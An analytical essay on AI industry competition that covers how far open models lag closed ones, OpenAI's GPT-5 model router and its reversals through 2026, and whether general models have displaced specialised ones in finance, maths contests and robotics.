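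Both weaknesses could be signs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi says he thinks Moonshot distilled some of Kimi K3's ability from Claude. He estimates that the model is at least four months behind, and his best guess is six. Distillation helps other companies stay close to the leaders at low cost, but it is much less useful for getting ahead of them, because it requires a stronger model to copy.

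Sources disagree about how the lag has changed over time, as they do about its present size, and a single release can completely change the apparent trend. On Stanford HAI's figures, open models came closest to closed ones in August 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest lag in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb finds that the lag was largest just a month earlier, at nearly ten months, when DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had only just matched Claude 3 Opus. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

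Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fade looks wrong on any of these measures. In the two-year scorecard of his essay, the grader marked only this prediction as clearly wrong, citing evidence that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind and much cheaper. One reader disagreed, arguing that open models were still far from the frontier and that investors were clearly betting on closed companies. The grader accepted that the very best models had stayed closed, as Aschenbrenner expected, and promised to reconsider the verdict if the lag exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

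The disagreement matters because Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy to deny other countries the most capable AI. A lag of a few months would only delay them, unless AI is by then speeding up research so much that a few months are decisive. The American lead over China was also small. In March 2026, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 Arena points, enough to win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two.

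Sernau's forecast did no better. Open models have not overtaken closed ones, and those that came close did so by becoming much larger, although he had told Google that giant models were slowing it down. The models that impressed him had around 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, over 200 times as many. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so the kind of AI Sernau imagined people running at home is much more than three months behind.

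Sernau was also wrong that customers would refuse to pay for closed models. Those models accounted for 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter in mid-2025, even though users there can easily switch to open ones. He could answer that he meant customers wouldn't pay if free models were of comparable quality, and that no free model has been comparable on difficult work.

### What the forecasts got right

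The number of companies at the frontier is still small. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models and describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". Vipra and Korinek allowed for a small number of leading producers, so their forecast has held up. The Arena gap between closed and open models almost disappeared in 2024 but reopened in 2025, which is a point in Aschenbrenner's favor.

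Close ratings can also hide large differences on hard work. Suppose voters find two models equally good on nine questions in ten and split evenly on those, but the better model wins 80% of the votes on the hard tenth. Its overall share is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%,

the same as for the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Zvi describes a difference of this kind within Anthropic's own range. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* he writes that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, but that it is the one to use for a difficult, complex or very long task.

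Some test results fit this too. In December 2025 the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within five points on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's model scored 52.9%, Anthropic's 37.6% and Google's 31.1%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that a year later Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. These gaps are large, but a different company led each time. On a test of business workflows in the same article, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 51.4%.

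Anthropic did briefly lead almost everywhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that in early July 2026 Claude Fable 5 came first on all eight of Artificial Analysis's specialised indices, which covered fields such as law, medicine and finance, and on the Arena's three main leaderboards. On the leaderboard for agents, it scored 16.6% above the average model, about twice the margin of OpenAI's best model. But a task in business strategy and operations cost $3.48 with Fable 5, compared with $0.03 with an open DeepSeek model that scored 12 points lower. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, and by the end of the month GPT-5.6 Sol led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

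A more lasting lead could still develop. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models could pull away from open ones if companies train them directly on user feedback. This would be a new version of the first-mover advantage, since a company with more users would get more feedback, build a better model and attract more users. The article predicts that the long-run gap between open and closed models will depend more on economics than on ability, because a company needs real revenue to attract further investment.

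Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka warns that closed laboratories may have reached a given score privately well before they released a model. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled concerned an internal model newer than Fable 5.2. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers the two reasonably close in ability, so here the public model was a fair guide to the private one. Hidden models would change the ranking of companies only if some were holding back much more than others. They matter more for the comparison with open models, whose developers usually publish their best work. The true lag of open models could be several months longer than the public one.

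### Who "anyone" was

Anthropic's forecast was about "companies" in the plural, so it did not require a single winner. Whether it has failed depends on who the founders thought could not catch up.

If "anyone" included established rivals, the forecast implies that the ranking of the leading companies should stabilize, but so far it has not. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index passed between Anthropic and OpenAI at least three times from June to November 2026.

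But "anyone" might have meant newcomers. Suppose that two or three leading companies each have a better model in reserve. A newcomer spends $10 billion to match the models on sale, and the leaders respond by cutting their prices or releasing what they had held back. The newcomer is behind again and has no way to recover its money. Investors who foresee this will not fund the attempt, so the leaders stay ahead of everyone else without pulling away from each other. This would also fit the small number of producers that Vipra and Korinek describe. It is a strained reading of a pitch deck, though, because an investor deciding whether to back Anthropic against OpenAI would naturally assume that "anyone" included OpenAI.

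Companies that started late or were far behind have also caught up. xAI, founded in 2023, was second on the Arena leaderboard by March 2026. Meta's best model was then 168 points behind Anthropic's on the same leaderboard, which means it would win only about 28 of every 100 votes between the two. In April Meta released Muse Spark, which was less than three points below the record on Epoch AI's index, or about two months behind at the usual rate of progress. Both companies could spend billions, so neither case is strong evidence about the chances of an ordinary start-up.

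Strictly speaking, it is too early to judge the forecast, because Anthropic was describing the cycles that would follow the best models of 2025 and 2026, and Meta and xAI caught up before those cycles began. The forecast will be wrong if a company that was well behind at the end of 2026 reaches the frontier with a later model.

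## OpenAI's attempt to merge its models into one

A company can replace its own models with a single one without beating its rivals, and OpenAI tried to do this with ChatGPT in 2025. At the time, OpenAI had the GPT series, which answered straight away, and the o-series of "reasoning" models, which first worked through a problem in writing. This made the o-series better at hard questions but slower and more expensive to run. Paying users chose among the models from a menu called the model picker.

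On February 12, 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a plan to stop making users choose between models. He wrote that the company hated the model picker as much as its users did and wanted to return to "magic unified intelligence". Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* that GPT-5 would unite the two families in a system that could use all of OpenAI's tools and think for a long time when needed.

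Altman promised a "system", a looser promise than one model. Two of his more specific statements soon proved wrong. He said OpenAI would not release its reasoning model o3 separately, and that GPT-4.5 would be its last model without reasoning. By August, ChatGPT's menu included both o3 and GPT-4.1, a newer model without reasoning.

Some users had liked having a choice. In *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person quoted a user who planned work with one company's model and carried it out with another's, as if they were different colleagues. Another poster worried that GPT-5 might give worse answers than GPT-4.5 because the system would often pick a weaker model.

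### What GPT-5 contained

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company billed it as "one unified system" that removed the need to choose among models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists the system's parts and the older model each one succeeded.

| Older model | GPT-5 successor | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fast answers to most questions |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller version of the fast model |
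| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning on harder problems |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller version of the reasoning model |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest and fastest, for developers only |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | Reasoning model with extra computation in parallel |

Although OpenAI had merged the model menu, ChatGPT still ran four models, plus the Pro setting, and a router chose which one would answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described this arrangement and said the company planned to combine the parts into a single model "in the near future". Even so, many users assumed that GPT-5 was one newly trained model, according to Goldman's *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

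### How the router worked and how it could fail

When a user sent a message, the router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools the answer would require and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limit, a mini version of the chosen model answered instead. OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and which answers were correct.

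The router could send a hard question to the fast model, which gave the user a poor answer, or an easy question to the reasoning model, which made the user wait longer for no benefit and OpenAI pay for the extra computation. The second mistake can be common even when the router is usually right, because most questions are easy. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions need reasoning and the router classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It sends 90 hard questions to the reasoning model, but also 90 of the 900 easy ones, so half of the long waits are unnecessary. The other ten hard questions get a quick, weak answer. OpenAI could make the router use the reasoning model more or less often, but reducing one kind of mistake would increase the other.

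Routing can also make answers inconsistent. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routers, told Goldman that GPT-5's router might sometimes send parts of one query to different models and get contradictory answers back. He could not confirm this from outside the company.

On launch day the router stopped working for several hours. In an update that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The worry on the developer forum had come true, at least for a day. Altman also promised to adjust how the router chose models and to show users which model was answering.

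### The reversals of August 2025

OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5. Willison notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no transition period. The loudest complaints were about GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. One user said that GPT-5 might be better at coding and complex reasoning, but that some people relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and emotional nuance.

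Altman relented the next day and said that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, would get GPT-4o back. By August 12, the model picker he had promised to remove was back after less than a week. All paying users could choose GPT-4o from it and turn on a setting to show other older models. The picker also had new modes. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT model picker returns as GPT-5 rollout faces user feedback* lists them as Auto, which used the router, and Fast and Thinking, which bypassed it.

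He still expected most people to let the router choose the model, predicting that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

Some early evidence suggested that the router was useful. On August 10, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison took the old figures as a sign that few people had used the menu to switch from GPT-4o to a reasoning model. The Plus figure is the better evidence for this, since those subscribers had good access to reasoning models and 93% of them did not use one on a typical day. But Altman gave these numbers only three days after the launch, when many people were trying out the new product, so some of the increase may not have lasted.

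### Why free users lost the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The claim came from one unnamed source, and the article gives no figure for the loss.

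It may seem odd that a feature which gave only 7% of free users a reasoning answer each day could noticeably reduce daily use. But small losses accumulate. Suppose the 7% are different people each day and one in 50 of them gives up on ChatGPT after a slow answer. ChatGPT then loses 0.14% of its free users a day, or about 4% in a month:

1 − (1 − 0.07 × 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The one-in-50 rate is invented, but a company that watches daily use closely would notice a loss of that size.

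OpenAI gave a different account, saying that it wanted "to maximize choice" and telling WIRED that users on these plans preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that the company was also saving money, because many people would never change the default. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, which fits the cost explanation, since they were paying for the extra computation. It also fits the speed explanation if people with harder questions are more willing to wait. Both explanations are plausible, and the public evidence is not enough to determine which mattered more.

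### Attachment to older models

Complaints about GPT-4o's removal were mostly a separate problem from the router. Even a perfect router could not have given users GPT-4o's manner, because it could no longer choose GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until April 3. The 0.1% figure understates how attached people were, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so most people counted in the total could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025 would be 700,000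 people.

Users made similar protests in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes one user who called it "the last great writing model" and another who said no newer model came close for cybersecurity research. By then individual subscribers no longer had a router that chose between fast answers and reasoning, so routing cannot have been the cause. Some people will probably object whenever a company replaces a model they have learned to work with, even if the new one scores better on every test.

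William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, gave Goldman another explanation for the anger in 2025. He thought people were mainly disappointed that GPT-5 was not a big enough improvement on GPT-4. That disappointment may have made them less forgiving of the router's faults, but it doesn't explain why so many asked for GPT-4o in particular.

### A partial merger in 2026

The merger was arguably only delayed. OpenAI had described the router as temporary, and it later combined the fast and reasoning models for some users. On August 6, 2026, almost exactly a year after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and deeper reasoning. OpenAI wanted a longer answer to feel like the same model taking more time, without the change of tone that came from switching models.

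But users now had to decide how much thinking a question needed. The table, based mainly on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), shows how this changed for a Plus subscriber.

| From | How a Plus subscriber chose |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Router, or GPT-5 Thinking selected by hand |
| August 12, 2025 | Auto, Fast or Thinking, plus older models |
| March 17, 2026 | Instant or Thinking, with automatic switching as an optional setting |
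| June 10, 2026 | Instant, Medium or High, with automatic switching still optional |
| August 6, 2026 | A slider for the amount of thinking |
| September 14, 2026 | The slider, with no automatic switching to deeper reasoning |

The last change removed the router's main function for Plus and Pro subscribers too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said in October that even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer move them to a higher level. In August 2025, the router had used such phrases as one of its signals. OpenAI still switched models automatically for safety reasons, and business customers could keep automatic reasoning.

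OpenAI therefore made more progress toward running one model than toward sparing users the choice. Altman's prediction about Auto also looks poor, although the company has not published how many people used that mode before it disappeared. The Decoder doubts that the slider is an improvement, because most users ignored the earlier menu and may ignore five levels of thinking too.

A later change may make automatic reasoning more attractive again. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, so users can start reading sooner. If long waits drove people away, OpenAI could now let the model think for longer without losing as many users. OpenAI told WIRED in 2025 that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

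The merger also covered only some of OpenAI's models. Ordinary chats used a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the one in Work and Codex, ChatGPT's modes for longer office tasks and programming. Free users got a smaller model, Luna. ChatGPT used separate models for voice conversations and for making images.

In November 2026 OpenAI released two main models together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. That difference in cost gives OpenAI a good reason to keep both.

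OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT that month named nine text models across Chat, Work and Codex, not counting the Pro versions separately. That was one more than the company had removed from the menu in August 2025. Most people had less choice than this comparison suggests, because the nine came from several generations and most were available only in Work and Codex. In ordinary chat, a free user had one model and a button marked "Think", while a Plus subscriber chose between GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 and then set the slider.

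In August 2025, three people gave Goldman predictions about whether routing would last. Jiaxuan You and Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the software company Anyscale, both expected it to. Nishihara argued that it is hard to build one model that is best at everything, and that a company with several models can upgrade one without retraining the rest. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, expected developers to alternate between routing and merging as engineering costs, energy limits and business pressures changed. All three were talking about the whole industry, so ChatGPT alone is not enough to show who was right. So far, OpenAI has come closest to the alternation that He predicted. It built a router, then merged two of the models behind it, and still sells several others.

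OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on December 23, along with GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in Work and Codex. The company says it will generally remove models once they are two generations old, so paying users will often have at least two generations to choose from.

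## General models against specialised ones

The expectation that one broadly trained kind of AI would replace systems built for single tasks has proved more accurate than forecasts that one model would take over or one company would lead. General models have overtaken specialised ones in much work with text and have mastered competition mathematics. Specialised systems still lead in fast, precise robot control, and they also seem to lead on scientific problems such as protein structure.

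### Where the expectation came from

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and reward, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computing power end up the most effective by a large margin. Programming human expertise into a system improves it quickly. But computing gets cheaper so fast that much more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it then perform better. Sutton recalled that chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue, which relied on massive search, beat Garry Kasparov.

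"The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's essay, is about methods, and one general method can produce many specialised systems. Deep Blue could only play chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm later learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Someone can accept everything in the essay and still expect a hospital to buy one system for X-rays and another for staff rotas.

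A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), came closer to predicting shared models. It described a long trend towards "homogenization", in which AI researchers first shared learning algorithms, then network designs, and finally, with GPT-3, the model itself. People had a reason to keep building on one model because it worked well on so many tasks, but every system adapted from it would inherit its defects. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) repeats this warning and adds that the "one model" idea locks everyone into the same recipe.

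*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on 604 tasks. With the same parameters, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The context determined whether it produced words, button presses or joint movements.

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet benefit fully from sharing what it learned between tasks, although Gato's developers expected large gains from a bigger model and a better formulation of the problem. Later work gave this expectation some support. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a single agent that handles objects, navigates, plays video games and uses computers, and that beat or nearly matched specialised systems. In simulated rooms it had not seen before, it picked up objects 83% of the time,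 beating a controller trained with exact information about the simulation.

### Bloomberg's financial model

The rival forecast was that companies would need models built for their own fields. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) wrote in *BloombergGPT* that existing specialised models, in fields such as science and medicine, showed that general models "cannot replace them". They hedged by training the model on about half financial documents, dated 2007 to mid-2022, and half general text. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million.

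OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on public tests scored out of 100, and also included small models trained for individual tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of comments about a particular company or topic | 88 | 75 | 87 |
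| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by 33 points on the questions about reports. This counts against Bloomberg's forecast, but Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. BLOOM, a general model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, is a better comparison. BloombergGPT beat it on all five tasks, by between 1 and 22 points, despite being less than a third of its size. Training on financial text therefore seems to have helped, but less than the general progress between BLOOM and GPT-4 did. To keep its advantage, Bloomberg would have had to train a new financial model each time general models improved.

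The small models did much better, coming close to GPT-4 or beating it on every task except the questions about reports. An old statistical method was the best at finding names, but its score of 83 depended on training it with agreements very similar to those in the test. It scored 17 when trained on a different kind of text. Small specialised models can be excellent and cheap for a task that never changes, given enough labelled examples. These scores are from 2023, and newer general models may have closed the remaining gaps.

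### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

Google's 2024 entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad consisted of two specialised systems, described in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first translated each problem into a formal language. For algebra and number theory, a system called AlphaProof then proposed possible answers and searched for a proof or disproof of each in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof trained on every proof that passed the check, which prepared it for harder problems. To give it enough practice, Google had a version of its Gemini language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.

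AlphaGeometry 2, which combined another language model with a program that makes logical deductions about shapes, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three more problems, including the hardest, but needed up to three days for some of them, far longer than human contestants get. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

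A year later Google entered a single model that worked in ordinary language, so no one had to translate the problems. It scored 35 points within the contest's time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that OpenAI credited general-purpose techniques for its own gold that summer but gave no technical details.

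Google's model was less general than this summary suggests, and a sceptic could reasonably call it a mathematics model. Luong and Lockhart say Google gave it extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of high-quality solutions, and hints about how to approach Olympiad problems.

The 2026 results make that objection less important. The investor Deedy Das gave that year's Olympiad problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that all four got full marks. A general model no longer needs a special entry to match a specialist on these problems. The specialist may still be better at harder mathematics, but the Olympiad can no longer measure that difference.

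### Further training and special tools

Many disputes about general and specialised AI are about where to draw the line between them. A developer can build a system for one task, train a general model further, or leave the model unchanged and add special software and instructions.

| What the developer does | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a general model as it is | Nothing | GPT-4 answering financial questions |
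| Adds special software or instructions | The tools around the model | Astra for Law, OpenAI's version of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers |
| Trains a general model further | The model's parameters | Google's 2025 Olympiad entry |
| Builds a system for one task | Everything | Deep Blue |

The software around a model, often called a harness, can greatly affect its test scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the test's standard harness. If one company reports a score from its own harness and a competitor reports one from the standard harness, most of the apparent gap between their models could come from the software.

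In November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the most accurate AI forecasters were still usually specialised systems with their own harnesses, built by start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Ordinary general models were about six months behind, so the start-ups have to keep improving their systems to stay ahead. At the rate models were improving on ForecastBench in late 2025, six months of progress improves the Brier score by only about 0.008.

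Programming contests show the same mixture of general and specialised methods. OpenAI entered its o1-ioi model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming equivalent of the mathematics contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the progress of OpenAI's reasoning models to more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, neither of which is specific to programming. But *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a language model that reached gold on the 2025 problems after further training on selected and artificial programming problems. Its developers then built another model specifically for the 2026 contest.

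One way to classify such systems is by how they benefit from a better general model. A start-up whose product is mostly a harness can put the new model inside it. A company that has trained a model further must repeat the training, and the builders of a system like Deep Blue gain nothing directly. By this standard, a good forecasting harness supports the expectation of a single general method, because the product improves along with general models. Someone who counts every product with a specialised purpose as a specialised system will reach the opposite conclusion.

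### Controlling robots

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis had nine general models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. Grasping was much harder, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. They placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

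Google's dedicated system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had a 96% success rate in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays in the order needed for each car. This rate is not comparable with that of the general models, which faced ten varied tasks in unfamiliar simulated rooms, while Google's robot repeated one job after weeks of additional training. Google's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of abilities, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

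Tests that give both kinds of model the same tasks are more informative. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes one from July 2026 on LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. The best general model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time when it controlled the arm directly, while MolmoAct, a dedicated robot model, scored 86%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded 95% of the time at placing a block in a bowl, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. It also briefly led another benchmark, RoboDojo, ahead of dedicated models.

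That lead depended on which tasks RoboDojo included. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled where a task required knowledge, such as arranging numbered tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The strongest dedicated models had the opposite profile. Suppose a general model succeeds at 90% of knowledge tasks and 20% of precision tasks, and a dedicated model at 30% and 60%. The general model has the higher average if more than 40% of the tasks require knowledge. With RoboDojo's 42 tasks, 17 knowledge tasks would put the general model first and 16 would put it second. (The success rates are invented.)

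General models are also slower, which is harder to fix. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a covered bowl, which a dedicated model did in seven seconds. One dedicated model, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and needs 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement. GPT-6 Astra probably has trillions of parameters, which makes it far too large to run inside a robot, and it pauses for seconds between movements. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that these delays can eventually be overcome, but a robot that depends on a remote model will still stop if its internet connection fails.

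Better software can reduce the delays without a new model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. When the controls let it send several commands at once, it succeeded in ten of ten attempts, up from five of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Anthropic also found that performance depended on how the model controlled the robot. In its tests, general models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose.

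Dedicated robot models are often built from general ones. Google researchers made an early and influential one, RT-2, by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced positions for the robot's gripper instead of words. Most of its successors begin with a small language model. The Stanford idea of a shared model that people adapt to different uses therefore fits robotics fairly well, even though a general chatbot cannot yet replace the adapted versions.

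The idea that general models will replace specialised ones fits protein structure prediction less well. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and trained it on structures that scientists had measured in the laboratory. A language model can run AlphaFold and explain the result, so a biologist might need to talk to only one AI, but the prediction would still come from a specialised system.

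### Why test scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. If progress in one ability brought none in others, general models would be of little use outside a few fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. If abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two randomly chosen models on one benchmark will also be better on the other about 75% of the time.

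The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people's test results in 1904 and explained it by a common factor, general intelligence. Epoch AI does something comparable for models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

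score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.15, a model ten points higher scores 82%, and one 20 points higher scores 95%. An increase in C raises the expected score on every benchmark.

The correlations don't explain why C increases. More computation and better data may improve many abilities at once, or companies may be working separately on each ability customers want. Either would make scores rise together, but only the first would give a general model a lasting advantage in fields where nobody has trained it.

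The common factor also looks stronger when a comparison includes models from different years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. For example, three models from 2023 and three from 2026 might take two benchmarks, with every newer model beating every older one on both. Even if the second benchmark reverses the order of the models within each year, the rank correlation across all six is 0.54. Someone choosing among the 2026 models would still find that the best on one benchmark was the worst on the other.

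Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that remained after removing the common factor, and found one that was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and mathematics, and Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that the number of factors found depends on whether the tests cover enough kinds of ability.

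Tasks that people find trivial are the hardest to fit on a single scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* adds human results to Epoch AI's method and tries four scales for different skills, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models. Even if scores on different benchmarks were almost perfectly correlated, that would not show that general models had replaced specialised ones, because almost all the models compared are general. Broad benchmarks are poorly suited to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which has no score on a law exam, or Deep Blue, which would rank last on every benchmark except chess.

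## Why no single model has displaced the rest

General models now do much of the work that specialised systems used to do, but none has displaced the others. Customers still divide their questions and money among several models, only partly because the models differ in ability.

### Price, speed and quality

The most capable model is often not the best value. A hypothetical company handles 1,000 requests a day, 900 of them easy and 100 hard. A cheap model costs 1 cent a request and answers every easy one correctly, but gets 60 of the hard ones wrong. A strong model costs 20 cents a request and makes no mistakes. Each mistake costs the company $2 to fix, and software that sorts easy requests from hard ones costs $6 a day.

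| Arrangement | Models | Sorting | Mistakes | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | $10 | – | $120 | $130 |
| Strong model alone | $200 | – | – | $200 |
| Both, with sorting | $29 | $6 | – | $35 |

Compared with using the strong model for everything, sorting saves the price difference on the 900 easy requests. It therefore pays only while

900 × (strong price − cheap price) > $6,

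or while the strong model costs at least two-thirds of a cent more per request. If the cheap model stays at 1 cent, the company should send everything to the strong model once its price falls below about 1.7 cents, even though the cheap model still costs less. A 29-fold fall in both prices would have the same effect, because what matters is the gap in cents. Real sorting software also makes mistakes, as ChatGPT's router did, so the switch would come a little sooner.

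Prices can differ widely between models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists June 2026 prices of $30 per million tokens for answers from GPT-5.5 and $1.50 for answers from Mistral Large. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies measure usage.

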